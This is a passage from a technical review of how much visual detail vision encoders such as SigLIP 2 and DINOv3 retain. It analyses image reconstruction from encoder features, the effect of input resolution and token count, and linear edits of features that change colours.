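Here z_S is a feature vector from the modified encoder, and z_T is the corresponding vector from the original. The penalty depends only on the vectors' directions, so the modified encoder can store detail in the length of each z_S.

The resulting autoencoder reached a PSNR of 25.2, compared with 18.94 for a standard RAE, which means its squared error was about a quarter as large. Without the noise added to make the features suitable for image generation, it reached 26.2. Its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 87%, slightly below the original DINOv3's 89%. The comparison with the RAE does not isolate the effect of the encoder, because the two systems also have different decoders.

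Chang and colleagues attribute the missing detail to the standard patch embedding, which they call an irreversible bottleneck. That seems inconsistent with the results of Rathjens and colleagues, who reconstructed images from a ViT's patch embedding at 38.3 decibels. More likely, the original patch embedding passes the detail on in a form that later blocks obscure, and the new one learns to encode it in a form that survives them. If so, the frozen blocks of DINOv3 can carry far more detail than they normally do.

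To support their focus on direction, Chang and colleagues set all feature vectors to the same length, trying four different lengths. The images barely changed, which suggests that discarding token lengths does little harm in this autoencoder. They then added what they call a "minimal amount of angular noise", and the images degraded severely. This noise was a random value with a standard deviation of 0.1, added to every channel of a vector of length 1. Over 768 channels, it has a length of about 2.8 and turns the vector by roughly 70 degrees, so the test doesn't show the effect of small changes in direction.

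*un²CLIP* (2025) attributes CLIP's weakness on visual detail to its global matching of images with text, and fine-tunes the image encoder using images alone. It builds on unCLIP, a generator that produces an image from a CLIP embedding. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder so that the generator can reproduce the original image from its embedding. The embeddings should also stay aligned with CLIP's text embeddings, because the generator was built for embeddings with this alignment. The method targets the embedding from CLIP's output layer, so improving it would not necessarily add detail to the patch tokens.

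*VFM-VAE* (2025) argues against training a new encoder to imitate a pretrained one, reporting that such distillation inevitably makes the original representation less robust. It keeps the encoder frozen and improves the decoder instead. The objection may also apply to Chang and colleagues' modified encoder, which learns to imitate DINOv3. Their linear probe on ordinary ImageNet photographs would detect a general fall in accuracy but could miss a loss of robustness that appears only on blurred, recoloured or otherwise unusual images.

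## Measuring the effect of input resolution

SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are well suited to testing the effect of input resolution because each comes in versions for 224, 256, 384 and 512 pixels with the same patch size and width. Allakhverdov and colleagues found that, within such a family, reconstructions improve as the input gets larger. They conclude that, for a fixed architecture, a finer token grid retains more visual information. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the study presents the scores as charts, and its significance tests compare SigLIP 2 with SigLIP at each resolution, not one resolution with another.

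The result seems odd at first, because these encoders output as many numbers as they take in at every resolution. Allakhverdov and colleagues write that higher resolution makes the encoder "more nearly invertible" but do not explain why.

### Tokens per scene

The encoder has more numbers for each part of the scene at higher resolution. The constant ratio doesn't show this because it compares the features with the resized image.

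COCO photographs are typically about 640 by 480 pixels, or 307,200 pixels and 921,600 colour values. At an input resolution of 224 pixels, there are 196 tokens, and each covers about 46 by 34 pixels of the original photograph. At 512 pixels, there are 1,024 tokens, and each covers 20 by 15 original pixels, about a fifth of the area covered by each token at 224. The table gives the arithmetic for a photograph of this size. The SAM row counts only the tokens that fall on the photograph, not on the padding.

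| Encoder input (pixels) | Tokens on the photograph | Original pixels per token | Feature numbers per original colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 196 | 1,567 | 0.16 |
| 256 | 256 | 1,200 | 0.21 |
| 384 | 576 | 533 | 0.48 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 300 | 0.85 |
| 1,024 (SAM) | 3,072 | 100 | 2.56 |

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an encoder kept only the average colour of each patch. Its features would give a mosaic of 14 by 14 tiles at 224 pixels and 32 by 32 at 512. The encoder would discard the same share of its input at both resolutions, but the larger mosaic would show much more of the scene. Real encoders keep far more than an average colour, but the same reasoning applies to whatever they lose within a patch. Allakhverdov and colleagues describe the remaining errors as small, localised distortions. A distortion the size of one patch covers 1,567 pixels of the original image at 224 and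 only 300 at 512.

So reconstructions could improve with resolution even if the encoder processed every patch the same way as before. That may not explain the whole improvement, because several other things change along with the number of tokens.

### What else changes when the input grows

More real detail enters the encoder. A 224-pixel input has 50,176 pixels, only 16% as many as the photograph.

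The 224-pixel and 512-pixel SigLIP encoders also have different weights, because each resolution is a separate checkpoint. For SigLIP 2, Tschannen and colleagues took a checkpoint from near the end of training, resized its position embeddings and continued training at each target size.

The decoder also gets more training data at higher resolution. Each resolution uses the same 115,000 photographs, but one epoch contains 22.5 million tokens at 224 pixels and 118 million at 512. If neither decoder had finished learning, the 512-pixel decoder would have an advantage unrelated to the encoder.

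Finally, the images that the judge encoders compare differ in size, which can make errors at high resolution look smaller than they are.

SAM is the clearest example of extra tokens without extra detail. Its standard preprocessing enlarges a 640 by 480 photograph to 1,024 by 768 and pads it to a square. Each 16 by 16 patch then covers 10 by 10 original pixels, or 300 colour values, and the token has 768 numbers to represent them. Enlarged pictures are also smooth, so neighbouring pixels are easy to predict from each other. The test photographs lack the detail of a true 1,024-pixel image, so a good reconstruction from SAM shows only that its features can hold an ordinary COCO photograph spread over a dense grid.

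COCO photographs stop providing additional detail at an even lower resolution. A 512-pixel square input is taller than a 480-pixel-high photograph, so resizing stretches the photograph vertically. Comparing resolutions above about 480 pixels requires larger photographs.

### Shrinking averages the errors away

Both judge encoders shrink a 512-pixel reconstruction before comparing it with the original, SigLIP 2 to 256 pixels and CLIP normally to 224. If m pixels merge into one, each with an error of variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, the variance of the merged error is

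σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls by a factor of m. Shrinking from 512 to 224 pixels merges about 5.2 pixels into one, which would raise the PSNR by 7.2 decibels. Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 merges about 21 and would raise it by 13.2 decibels. A reconstruction that starts at 224 pixels isn't shrunk, so it doesn't gain this increase.

Shrinking images before comparing them can completely hide missing texture. If a 512-pixel image has black and white stripes one pixel wide and the decoder returns flat grey, every pixel is wrong at full size. When both images are shrunk by half, each pair of stripes averages to the same grey as the reconstruction, so the error is zero.

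Scoring at a small size is legitimate if the aim is to find out how well a small version of the scene survives. It can't support a claim about fine detail. For that, the tester has to score every reconstruction at the larger size. Let x be the photograph, D the step that shrinks it to the encoder's input, U the step that enlarges an image back to full size, and x̂ the decoder's output. The squared error at full size then splits in two:

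‖x − Ux̂‖² = ‖x − UDx‖² + ‖U(Dx − x̂)‖²

The equation is exact if D averages whole blocks of pixels and U copies each average back over its block. It is approximate for the smoother resizing that most software uses. The term ‖x − UDx‖² is the loss from resizing, which can be measured without an encoder. The other term comes from the encoder and decoder. Reporting the two separately shows whether a poor result at 224 pixels comes from the encoder or from resizing the photograph.

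A study also needs to state whether it compares reconstructions with the full-size photograph or the resized one. Allakhverdov and colleagues use the same symbol for the encoder's input and for the original in their similarity score, which suggests that they compare with the resized photograph. If so, their score doesn't penalize a low-resolution encoder for detail lost in resizing, as a comparison with the full-size photograph would.

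### Separating detail from tokens

Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of producing 512-pixel images with a representation autoencoder. One used 1,024 tokens and reached an rFID of 0.53. The other used the 256 tokens of the smaller image, with a decoder that turned each token into a square of pixels twice as wide, and reached 0.97. They call this 83% increase slight. They tried the second method because a generator that produces a quarter as many tokens is about four times as efficient.

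This comparison does not isolate the effect of token count, because the 256 tokens come from a smaller input, which gave the encoder a quarter of the pixels as well as a quarter of the tokens. The usual rFID calculation also shrinks images to 299 pixels for the Inception network, which hides much of the extra detail a 512-pixel image can hold. The loss of fine detail may therefore be larger than the scores suggest.

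*PaliGemma* (2024) includes the control that this comparison lacks. PaliGemma is a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model from Google that feeds the output of a SigLIP encoder to the Gemma language model. A 224-pixel image gives 256 tokens, and a 448-pixel image gives 1,024. Scores on many tasks rise with resolution. To find out why, the researchers shrank every image to 224 pixels, enlarged it back to 448, and trained and tested the model on these blurred images. The model therefore received as many tokens as a normal 448-pixel image gives, but only the detail of a 224-pixel image.

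On every task that benefits from higher resolution, roughly half of the improvement came from extra detail and half from extra tokens.

The result probably doesn't carry over to pixel reconstruction in the same proportions. A longer sequence gives the encoder more tokens and also gives Gemma more computation for each image, and the experiment counts both as the effect of tokens. It also measures the effect of tokens only on low-detail images and the effect of detail only with 1,024 tokens. If extra detail helps less when there are few tokens to hold it, the split between the two effects depends on which change is made first.

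Task scores measure what an encoder retains only indirectly, because they also depend on the language model. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) reports the accuracy of larger language models with the same type of image encoder. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, going from 224 to 448 pixels raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.7 to 76.0. The 10-billion-parameter model scored 83.1 at 224 pixels. Evidently, many of the questions the smaller model got wrong can be answered from a 224-pixel input.

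Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, ran a related test on ten models from several families without retraining them. They enlarged images by factors from 1.5 to 6 using bicubic interpolation, which adds pixels but no detail, and asked the models 1,000 questions. Some models improved at 1.5 times the original size and got worse beyond that, while others got worse from the first enlargement.

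They also measured the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over the different sizes. Mistral's Pixtral kept 89%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL kept 84% in its 2-billion-parameter version but only 68% in its 8-billion-parameter version. PaliGemma improved with the same kind of enlargement, but it had been trained on enlarged images. The results probably differ because a model has to learn to use the extra tokens, although the models and tasks also differ.

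Enlargement sometimes turned wrong answers into right ones. Schild and de Melo report that 30% to 49% of the initially wrong answers became correct, depending on the model and the kind of change, and they infer that many errors come from the way the default image is divided into tokens. These percentages probably overstate the share of errors with that cause, because some answers become correct by chance. One of the five benchmarks, MME, asks yes-or-no questions, so any change to a wrong answer makes it right. On multiple-choice questions, a model that guesses again will sometimes be correct.

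### More detail in the same number of tokens

Yang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *SigLIP-HD by Fine-to-Coarse Supervision*, added detail while keeping the number of tokens fixed, whereas PaliGemma's experiment added tokens without detail. They used a SigLIP 2 encoder with 429 million parameters that turns a 512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens. They also took a 1,024-pixel version of the image, cut it into four 512-pixel windows and encoded each window separately. They reassembled the results into a 64 × 64 grid, reduced it to 32 × 32 by interpolation, and averaged it with the features of the 512-pixel version. The language model received 1,024 tokens in every case.

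The table shows the accuracy of a vision-language model built on these features. DocVQA consists of questions about scanned documents, and TextVQA of questions about text in photographs. The last row gives results for an encoder that Yang and colleagues trained afterwards, which is described below.

| Image sizes encoded | DocVQA | TextVQA | Average of 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32.2 | 61.0 | 55.8 |
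| 1,024 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 56.3 |
| 512 and 1,024 | 37.0 | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| 512, 1,024 and 1,536 | 36.1 | 64.4 | 57.6 |
| 512 (SigLIP-HD) | 34.7 | 63.1 | 57.4 |

Adding the 1,024-pixel version improved scores on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The 1,024 tokens of a 512-pixel image can therefore hold more useful detail than SigLIP 2 normally encodes in them. The encoder has to process five images instead of one, so only the language model's computation stays constant. Adding a third size brought no further improvement on average, possibly because the tokens could hold no more detail or because averaging three sets of features blurs them.

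Yang and colleagues then asked whether the encoder could produce the better features from the 512-pixel image alone. They made a trainable copy of SigLIP 2 and gave it only that image. Its target was

F_target = ½ (F₅₁₂ + S(F₁₀₂₄))

where F₅₁₂ and F₁₀₂₄ are the original encoder's features for the two sizes and S is the interpolation to a 32 × 32 grid. Training minimised the absolute difference between the copy's features and this target on 4.5 million images, which took 34 hours on 32 A100 graphics processors. The result is SigLIP-HD.

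SigLIP-HD closed about half of the gap on DocVQA (2.5 of 4.8 points) and two thirds of the gap on TextVQA (2.1 of 3.2), even though it never received the larger image. So something besides input resolution also limited SigLIP 2. The image at 512 pixels held details that would have helped answer the questions, but SigLIP 2's original features either lacked them or stored them in a form the language model couldn't use.

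Some of the gain may come from predicting details that are absent from the 512-pixel image. The target contains these details, and the copy can reduce its loss by inferring them from context, much as a pixel decoder infers that grass is green. The training images also included documents and photographs of text, so some of the gain may come from additional training on such material.

Larger inputs still improve results on documents more than SigLIP-HD does. When Yang and colleagues used training data with more text in it, the DocVQA score at 512 pixels was 56.0 with SigLIP 2 and 59.6 with SigLIP-HD. Ordinary SigLIP 2 reached 67.6 when images were cut into tiles, with up to four tiles' worth of tokens. Yang and colleagues accept that shrinking an image may destroy some details completely, and they do not expect their method to replace high-resolution input.

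All of these results measure question answering, and none measures how accurately pixels can be reconstructed from the features. A reconstruction test would be easy to add because one decoder design would suit both encoders. The model card from Yang and colleagues describes SigLIP-HD as identical to SigLIP 2 in architecture, input and output, with 1,024 tokens of 1,152 numbers each. I would not assume that SigLIP-HD would score higher on PSNR, because it is trained to match SigLIP 2's own features at a finer scale, and those features may leave out texture at any scale.

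### Running an encoder at a size it did not train on

A tester could try to avoid the problem of separate checkpoints by running one encoder at several sizes, but position embeddings make this difficult. A SigLIP encoder trained at 224 pixels has one learned position vector for each of its 196 patches. At 512 pixels it needs 1,024, so the tester has to interpolate between the learned ones. Objects also cover more patches than they did during training.

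In the experiment above, Yang and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the four separate windows with a single pass over the whole 1,024-pixel image, using interpolated position embeddings. The DocVQA score fell from 37.0 to 33.5, compared with 32.2 with no high-resolution image. On HRBench, which tests large images, accuracy fell from 47.9 to 41.5, compared with 41.3 with no high-resolution image. The encoder received the same pixels and produced the same number of tokens both times, but the unfamiliar input size removed most of the benefit of the added detail.

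Tokens in one window cannot exchange information with tokens in another, which is a drawback of using windows. Overlapping the windows by half lowered the DocVQA score to 34.8, although it might be expected to help, and Yang and colleagues are not sure why.

*PaliGemma* tested checkpoints on image sizes they were not trained for. The 448-pixel checkpoint did significantly worse on 224-pixel images than the 224-pixel checkpoint, despite slightly more pretraining. The 224-pixel checkpoint improved with 448-pixel images, but stayed far behind the checkpoint trained for them. Cutting the larger image into four windows gave results in between. If a decoder were trained on features from an image size the encoder was not trained for, its results would therefore partly reflect how poorly the encoder handles that size.

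Some published reconstruction scores come from encoders run at a resolution they weren't trained on. Zheng and colleagues used MAE at 256 pixels, although its standard checkpoints were trained at 224. MAE still had the best reconstruction score of their three encoders, so the small change in size apparently did little harm. Further training can adapt an encoder to a new size. Yang and colleagues moved a CLIP encoder from 336 to 518 pixels by interpolating its position embeddings and then training it to match features from several image sizes. Its DocVQA score rose from 22.4 to 33.2, though the new version produces more than twice as many tokens.

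Many recent models, including Pixtral, the Qwen-VL series and Intern-S1-Pro, accept images at their original size. Several use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors in self-attention by angles that depend on each patch's row and column. Attention then depends on the distance between two patches, and these models have no table of positions to interpolate.

Schild and de Melo placed images on larger white canvases, which adds tokens but leaves the picture itself unchanged. Extending the canvas in both directions lowered accuracy by 10% at most and hardly affected the native-resolution models. Extending it in one direction adds fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 5% to 18%. Of the questions Pixtral had originally answered correctly, it still answered 71% correctly when the canvas was extended in both directions and 52% when it was extended in one. Extra empty tokens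 can't explain this pattern, which Schild and de Melo attribute to position encodings that long, narrow images push outside the range used in training.

They also checked whether white areas themselves are harmful by whitening everything in a photograph except the region a question was about. Every model improved, which supports their view that white space is harmless. But whitening also removes distracting objects, and the benefit of removing them could have masked a small harm.

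Even models that accept images at native resolution have a token budget, and the software shrinks any image that exceeds it. A plot of reconstruction quality against image size will flatten at the budget because of this resizing, not because of a limit in the encoder.

### Text as a second measure

Testing whether a model can read small letters is a way to measure retained detail without a pixel decoder. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured the smallest letters that vision-language models can read on canvases of different sizes. For Google's Gemini Flash at its high-resolution setting, these were 0.15 of a token tall on a 1,024-pixel canvas and 0.06 of a token tall on an 8,000-pixel canvas. Each token of the larger image evidently carried more detail, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much detail this model can pick up.

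The results are consistent with Flash shrinking large images to a fixed length on the long side and leaving smaller ones unchanged. That length is an estimated 1,300 pixels at the lowest setting and 3,100 to 3,400 at the highest, with each token covering a square roughly 60 to 70 pixels wide. This account is inferred from the model's answers and does not come from Google. On the smaller canvases, the related model Flash-Lite needed letters 4.2 to 4.9 pixels tall at the two highest settings, close to the 5 pixels per character below which Wu and colleagues treat text as illegible.

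If a similar threshold applied to SigLIP, a letter in a 480-pixel-high photograph would have to be about 10 pixels tall to be legible at an input of 224 pixels, but only 4 or 5 pixels tall at 512. If the photograph contained text between those heights, resizing alone could cause a visible difference between the two reconstructions.

The encoder in DeepSeek-OCR, a document reader that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, merges patches until each vision token covers 64 by 64 pixels. DeepSeek reports about 97% accuracy when a page has fewer than ten text tokens (words or parts of words) per vision token, and about 60% at twenty. But a language model writes the output, and it can guess unreadable words from context. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested this by corrupting the text so that context no longer helped, and reports that accuracy dropped from about 90% to 20%.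 The 97% is therefore an upper estimate of how much text the vision tokens themselves hold. Random strings of letters would be a better test of the encoder, because the language model can't guess them from context.

### A test that changes one thing at a time

No published reconstruction study has separated these factors, but combining the methods above can do it. SigLIP 2 has B/16 checkpoints for 256 and 512 pixels, which are enough for the following six runs. The photographs should be well over 512 pixels on each side, so that every 512-pixel version contains real detail.

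| Run | Detail in the image | Checkpoint | How the image enters | Tokens | What the run isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 256 | 256 | Whole | 256 | Starting point |
| Enlarged | 256 | 256 | Enlarged to 512, in four windows | 1,024 | More tokens, compared with Small |
| Detailed | 512 | 256 | Four windows | 1,024 | More detail, compared with Enlarged |
| Pooled | 512 | 256 | Four windows, features averaged | 256 | More detail at equal tokens, compared with Small |
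| Unfamiliar | 512 | 256 | Whole, positions interpolated | 1,024 | Untrained size, compared with Detailed |
| Trained | 512 | 512 | Whole | 1,024 | Training at that size, compared with Unfamiliar |

Each run needs its own decoder, and every decoder should predict the same 512-pixel image with squared error as its only loss. Runs with 256 tokens need one more upsampling step than runs with 1,024. A fixed number of epochs would favour decoders with 1,024 tokens because they get more training examples from each photograph, so training should continue until the score on held-out images stops improving. Training each decoder from at least three random starts would show how much the scores vary by chance.

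The main score is PSNR at 512 pixels, and a second PSNR is measured after shrinking every output to 256 pixels. A gain only at 512 pixels reflects finer detail, while a gain at both sizes means the coarser structure has improved too. Adding rendered strings of random letters, from 3 to 20 pixels tall, would show the smallest letters that remain legible in each run.

One more decoder gives an upper limit for comparison. It predicts the 512-pixel image directly from the 256-pixel one, without an encoder. Small and Enlarged both start from the 256-pixel image, so neither can hold more information than it does. If Enlarged comes much closer to this limit than Small, SigLIP 2 loses less of a scene when it uses more tokens to encode it. If both fall equally short, the improvement that Allakhverdov and colleagues saw at higher resolutions must come mainly from the added detail or from the further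 training at each size.

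## Changing the features and decoding the result

A researcher can also change the features before decoding them and see how the picture changes. This tests how the encoder organises a detail, whereas decoding unaltered features tests whether it keeps the detail at all. If one simple operation on the tokens turns every red object blue, the encoder must represent colour in much the same way for different objects, such as buses and flowers.

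Allakhverdov and colleagues set up such a test with three changes to colour. Let E be the encoder, R the decoder, x a photograph and T a change to its pixels. They look for an operation A on the features for which

R(A(E(x))) ≈ R(E(T(x)))

The left side edits the features of the original photograph and decodes them, while the right side edits the photograph itself before encoding and decoding it. Both pictures come from the same decoder, so its blur affects both. Comparing the left side with T(x) directly would count that blur as an error in the edit.

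### Swapping red and blue

For the main experiment, Allakhverdov and colleagues took 1,024 images from the COCO validation set and made a copy of each with the red and blue channels swapped. They encoded both versions and paired every token f of an original with the token f* at the same position in its copy. With 224-pixel inputs, this gives 200,704 pairs. They looked for a single 768 by 768 matrix Q that turns f into f* for every pair. Because Q acts on one token at a time, it cannot move information between parts of the image.

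They required Q to be orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. Finding the best such matrix is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

minimise Σ ‖Qf − f*‖² subject to QᵀQ = I

*Geometric Stability* (2026), a paper on comparing representations, gives the standard solution, Q = UVᵀ. U and V come from the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where M is the sum of the products f*fᵀ over all pairs. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, the amounts by which M stretches space along different axes, so leaving it out removes the stretching.

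Suppose each token had only two numbers, for redness and blueness. A red token (2, 0) becomes (0, 2) in the swapped copy, and a blue token (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). M is (0 1; 4 0), where the semicolon separates the rows, and its singular values are 4 and 1. Replacing both with 1 gives Q = (0 1; 1 0), the matrix that swaps the two numbers.

Swapping the channels twice restores the photograph, so applying Q twice should restore the features, or Q² = I. An eigenvector v of Q is a direction that Q only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ, so Qv = λv. Applying Q again gives v = Q²v = λ²v, so λ must be 1 or −1. In the example, Q leaves (1, 1) unchanged because it has equal red and blue, and turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1). The swap therefore divides the feature space into directions it leaves unchanged (λ = 1) and directions it reverses (λ = −1).

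Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted three versions of the matrix. One had to be orthogonal and its own inverse, another only had to be orthogonal, and the third was fitted by linear regression with no constraints. The decoder had trained on tokens of unit length, so they rescaled the regression's output to that length. On new images, all three versions produced pictures that looked nearly identical to the reconstruction of the swapped photograph.

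The eigenvalues of all three maps clustered near 1 and −1. The constraints guarantee this for the version that is its own inverse, and they force every eigenvalue of the other orthogonal version to have absolute value 1. The unconstrained regression is better evidence because nothing in its fitting required the pattern. Allakhverdov and colleagues similarly note on their project page that the unconstrained map roughly preserves the expected properties.

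### Whether rotations encode colour

The study concludes that "orthogonal rotations — rather than spatial transformations — control color encoding". The claim about spatial transformations is well supported, because a matrix that never mixes positions was enough to swap the colours.

The claim about rotations is weaker. The unconstrained map worked about as well, so the edit does not depend on orthogonality. Allakhverdov and colleagues report eigenvalues near 1 and −1, but these do not establish that a map is orthogonal. For example, the matrix (0 2; ½ 0) swaps two numbers while doubling one and halving the other. Applying it twice restores the original numbers, and its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, yet it changes the lengths of vectors. The singular values of the unconstrained map would be a better test, because an orthogonal matrix has only singular values of 1, while the example matrix has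 2 and ½.

The eigenvalues may also reflect the swap itself more than anything the encoder learned. Ignoring position embeddings, the patch embedding maps a patch's list of pixel values p to a token Wp, where W is a matrix. If the matrix S swaps the colours in p, the matching operation on the token is WSW⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as S for any invertible W, even a random one. For a 16 by 16 patch, 512 of these eigenvalues are 1 and 256 are −1. Something like this pattern still appears at the final layer, which is notable because the transformer blocks are not linear. Repeating the experiment on an encoder with random weights would show how much of that is due to training.

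Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026), in *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, ran an independent test on different networks. They applied many kinds of edits to photographs of cars, birds and bedrooms, and trained models to predict the edited image's features from the original's. The models ranged from one linear map shared by all positions to a four-layer transformer that could combine information from the whole image. They then used a diffusion model to turn the predicted features into pictures.

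A 60-degree hue shift and conversion to grey worked reliably with most of these models, at every depth tested. The shared linear map was often nearly as good as the transformer on SwinV2 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt, but less consistently on DINOv3. The linear map also handled some edits specific to one kind of object, such as painting a car's body blue. Adding a teddy bear to a bed was harder, and models that could use the surrounding context often did better.

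Krey and colleagues also measured how evenly the singular values of their linear maps were spread. For the last stage of ConvNeXt, which has 1,024 channels, a pure rotation would score 6.93, and the fitted maps scored between 5.4 and 6.5. The maps therefore stretched some directions more than others, and SwinV2 showed a similar pattern. This is a reason not to assume that colour edits are rotations in general, although it does not refute the claim about SigLIP 2, which is a different encoder. Some of the stretching may also come from the fitting, because a regression shrinks whatever it cannot predict. Krey and colleagues claim only that a linear map is often sufficient for prediction, not that the features are intrinsically linear.

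Even for a single pixel, swapping red and blue is a reflection. A cyclic change, in which red becomes green, green becomes blue and blue becomes red, is a rotation of the three colour values. Applying it three times restores the image, so its eigenvalues satisfy λ³ = 1 and are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i. If an unconstrained map had eigenvalues clustered at these three points, it would be stronger evidence than the swap provides, because noise in the fit is unlikely to produce those clusters.

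### Weakening the blue channel

In their next experiment, Allakhverdov and colleagues multiplied the blue channel by 0.9 and fitted an unconstrained linear map A to the resulting pairs of tokens. Repeating the change in pixels makes the blue fade towards zero. Removing blue completely is a projection (doing it again has no further effect), so its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. If A behaves the same way, the powers λⁿ of each of its eigenvalues λ must approach 0 or 1 as n grows, so each eigenvalue must either equal 1 or have an absolute value below 1.

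The fitted map met this condition, but the test is not very demanding because least-squares fitting tends to produce eigenvalues smaller than 1 anyway. Where f does not fully determine f*, the fit reduces its average error by predicting a smaller value. A more specific prediction would be a cluster of eigenvalues at 0.9, the eigenvalue for blue in the pixels.

Allakhverdov and colleagues also applied the map 4, 8 and 12 times before decoding. They describe the result after 12 applications as nearly identical to the photograph with its blue channel set to zero. However, applying the pixel operation 12 times would leave 0.9¹² = 28% of the blue, so a blue value of 200 would fall to 56. Either the map removes blue faster than the pixel operation, or the difference is too small to notice by eye, which is plausible because blue contributes little to perceived brightness. Measuring the average blue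 value in the decoded pictures would show which explanation is correct.

The table gives the eigenvalues of several changes to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel.

| Change | Eigenvalues | Effect of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap red and blue | 1, 1, −1 | Twice restores the image |
| Cycle red, green and blue | 1, −0.5 ± 0.87i | Three times restores the image |
| Multiply blue by 0.9 | 1, 1, 0.9 | Blue fades towards zero |
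| Convert to grey | 1, 0, 0 | No further change |

### Colouring grey photographs

The colour transformation that turns a photograph grey has two eigenvalues of 0, so no operation on the pixels can reverse it. For example, a red car and a green car of the same brightness become the same grey. Allakhverdov and colleagues nevertheless fitted a linear map from the tokens of grey images to those of the colour originals. When they applied it to the tokens of grey photographs and decoded the result, skin, trees, grass, sky and animals of uniform colour had convincing colours. They acknowledge that the method works only to the extent that things have consistent colours in the real world.

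This limit arises because least squares averages over whatever the input does not determine, here the colour. For grass the average is green, but mugs come in many colours, so their average is probably a dull shade that few of them had. The map supplies typical colours and cannot recover the actual ones, so the experiment does not measure how much of an image's colour the encoder retains.

Features of a grey image may indicate what colour its contents usually have. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested this without a decoder. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of objects, each with one of ten typical colours, and converted them to grey. They also evened out the distribution of brightness so that a classifier could not just learn that yellow things are light. They then trained a linear classifier to predict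 the typical colour from an encoder's features, averaged over the patches, and tested it on kinds of objects that were not in the training data.

At the best layer of each encoder, the classifier predicted the right colour for 40% to 44% of the objects. Always guessing the most common colour would be right for 14%, and the classifier reached 76% to 82% on the original colour images. The encoders included CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. MAE learned from pixels alone and reached 40%, so an encoder can learn to associate objects with colours without captions.

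Chen and colleagues also converted pictures of objects in altered colours, such as a blue strawberry, to grey. The classifier could still predict the object's typical colour well above chance, but it rarely predicted the altered colour better than chance. So a colouring map would presumably turn the blue strawberry red.

Allakhverdov and colleagues argue that a successful colouring map would show that the encoder's feature space reflects real-world meaning. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this. In the later layers of most encoders, the predicted colour matched the typical colour of the object recognised by a second classifier 55% to 65% of the time. But the best colouring results include sky and grass, which a much simpler system could identify from their texture and position. Fitting the same map to tokens from the patch embedding would show how well those cues alone predict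 colour.

### Ruling out the decoder

The decoder could be responsible for some of these effects. Allakhverdov and colleagues argue that the decoder and the feature edits are independent given the encoder. They train the decoder without the colour changes, fit the edits without the decoder, and use different images for each. The decoder therefore cannot have learned to make the edits look right.

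Even an independent decoder is biased towards ordinary photographs. In the swap, this bias works against the edit, so an unusual colour that survives decoding must come from the features, as with the green stop sign earlier. When grey photographs are coloured, the bias works in the edit's favour, because the decoder may add green to the grass by itself. Decoding the grey features without the colouring map would show how much colour the decoder adds.

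The decoder can also hide errors in the edited features if it ignores the channels where they occur. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring the map before decoding, on images that were not part of the fit:

1 − Σ‖Af − f*‖² / Σ‖f − f*‖²

The score is 1 if the map predicts the changed tokens perfectly and 0 if it does no better than leaving the tokens as they were. Allakhverdov and colleagues support their edits mainly with example pictures and plots of eigenvalues. Krey and colleagues compared the predicted change in the features with the actual change. The directions of the two changes agreed well for edits that affect the whole picture, but much less well for local edits.

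*Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* also reports in its abstract that experiments with vision-language models confirm that the swaps change the colours in the reconstructions. Such a model can judge thousands of pictures, but it may not report colours accurately. When Chen and colleagues showed three vision-language models grey pictures and asked for the colour of the object, the models answered "grey" only 15% to 23% of the time. A model that tends to name an object's usual colour will miss some successful swaps, so this bias is unlikely to explain a positive result. The same bias would make the model overestimate how often colouring works, because it may name the usual colour of an object that is still grey.

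Krey and colleagues also used a vision-language model as a judge. It rejected successful edits because the pictures were blurry, and sometimes described an edit as visible but then answered that it was absent. Even after they gave it more detailed instructions, its verdicts agreed only loosely with feature similarity. For a typical combination of network, map and edit on the bedroom images, a picture judged successful had higher feature similarity than one judged unsuccessful in about 61% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

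In their recolouring experiment, Rathjens and colleagues also estimated colour retention numerically, using the average pixel difference between the reconstructions of six recoloured versions of each image. If this difference shrinks with depth, later features probably distinguish the colours less. But other changes can also affect the difference. At one late stage of DETR it rose again, probably because object shapes had become distorted.

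A tester could adapt their experiment with noisy tokens by applying the swap matrix Q, instead of noise, only to the tokens that cover a red bus. If the bus turns blue and the road around it keeps its colour, those tokens hold the bus's colour locally. If the bus stays partly red, the decoder must be taking some of the bus's colour from the surrounding tokens.

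## What a reconstruction does and does not show about the encoder

People often infer too much from a reconstruction. It can show details that the encoder does not represent, and it can omit details that the encoder does represent. A sharper reconstruction does not necessarily mean better features, and a vision-language model built on the encoder may be unable to use the details that the reconstruction shows.

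### When a detail appears in the reconstruction

A detail in the reconstruction may come from the features or from the decoder's guesses. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* gives a formula for what the features contribute. For a family V of allowed predictors, features h and an image x, the usable information is

I_V(h → x) = H_V(x | ∅) − H_V(x | h)

H_V(x | h) is the lowest average loss any predictor in V can reach with the features, and H_V(x | ∅) is the lowest without them. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigns to the true image. If the predictors are decoders whose pixel errors follow a normal distribution of fixed width, the usable information is proportional to the mean squared error (MSE) of always predicting the mean image minus the MSE of the best decoder.

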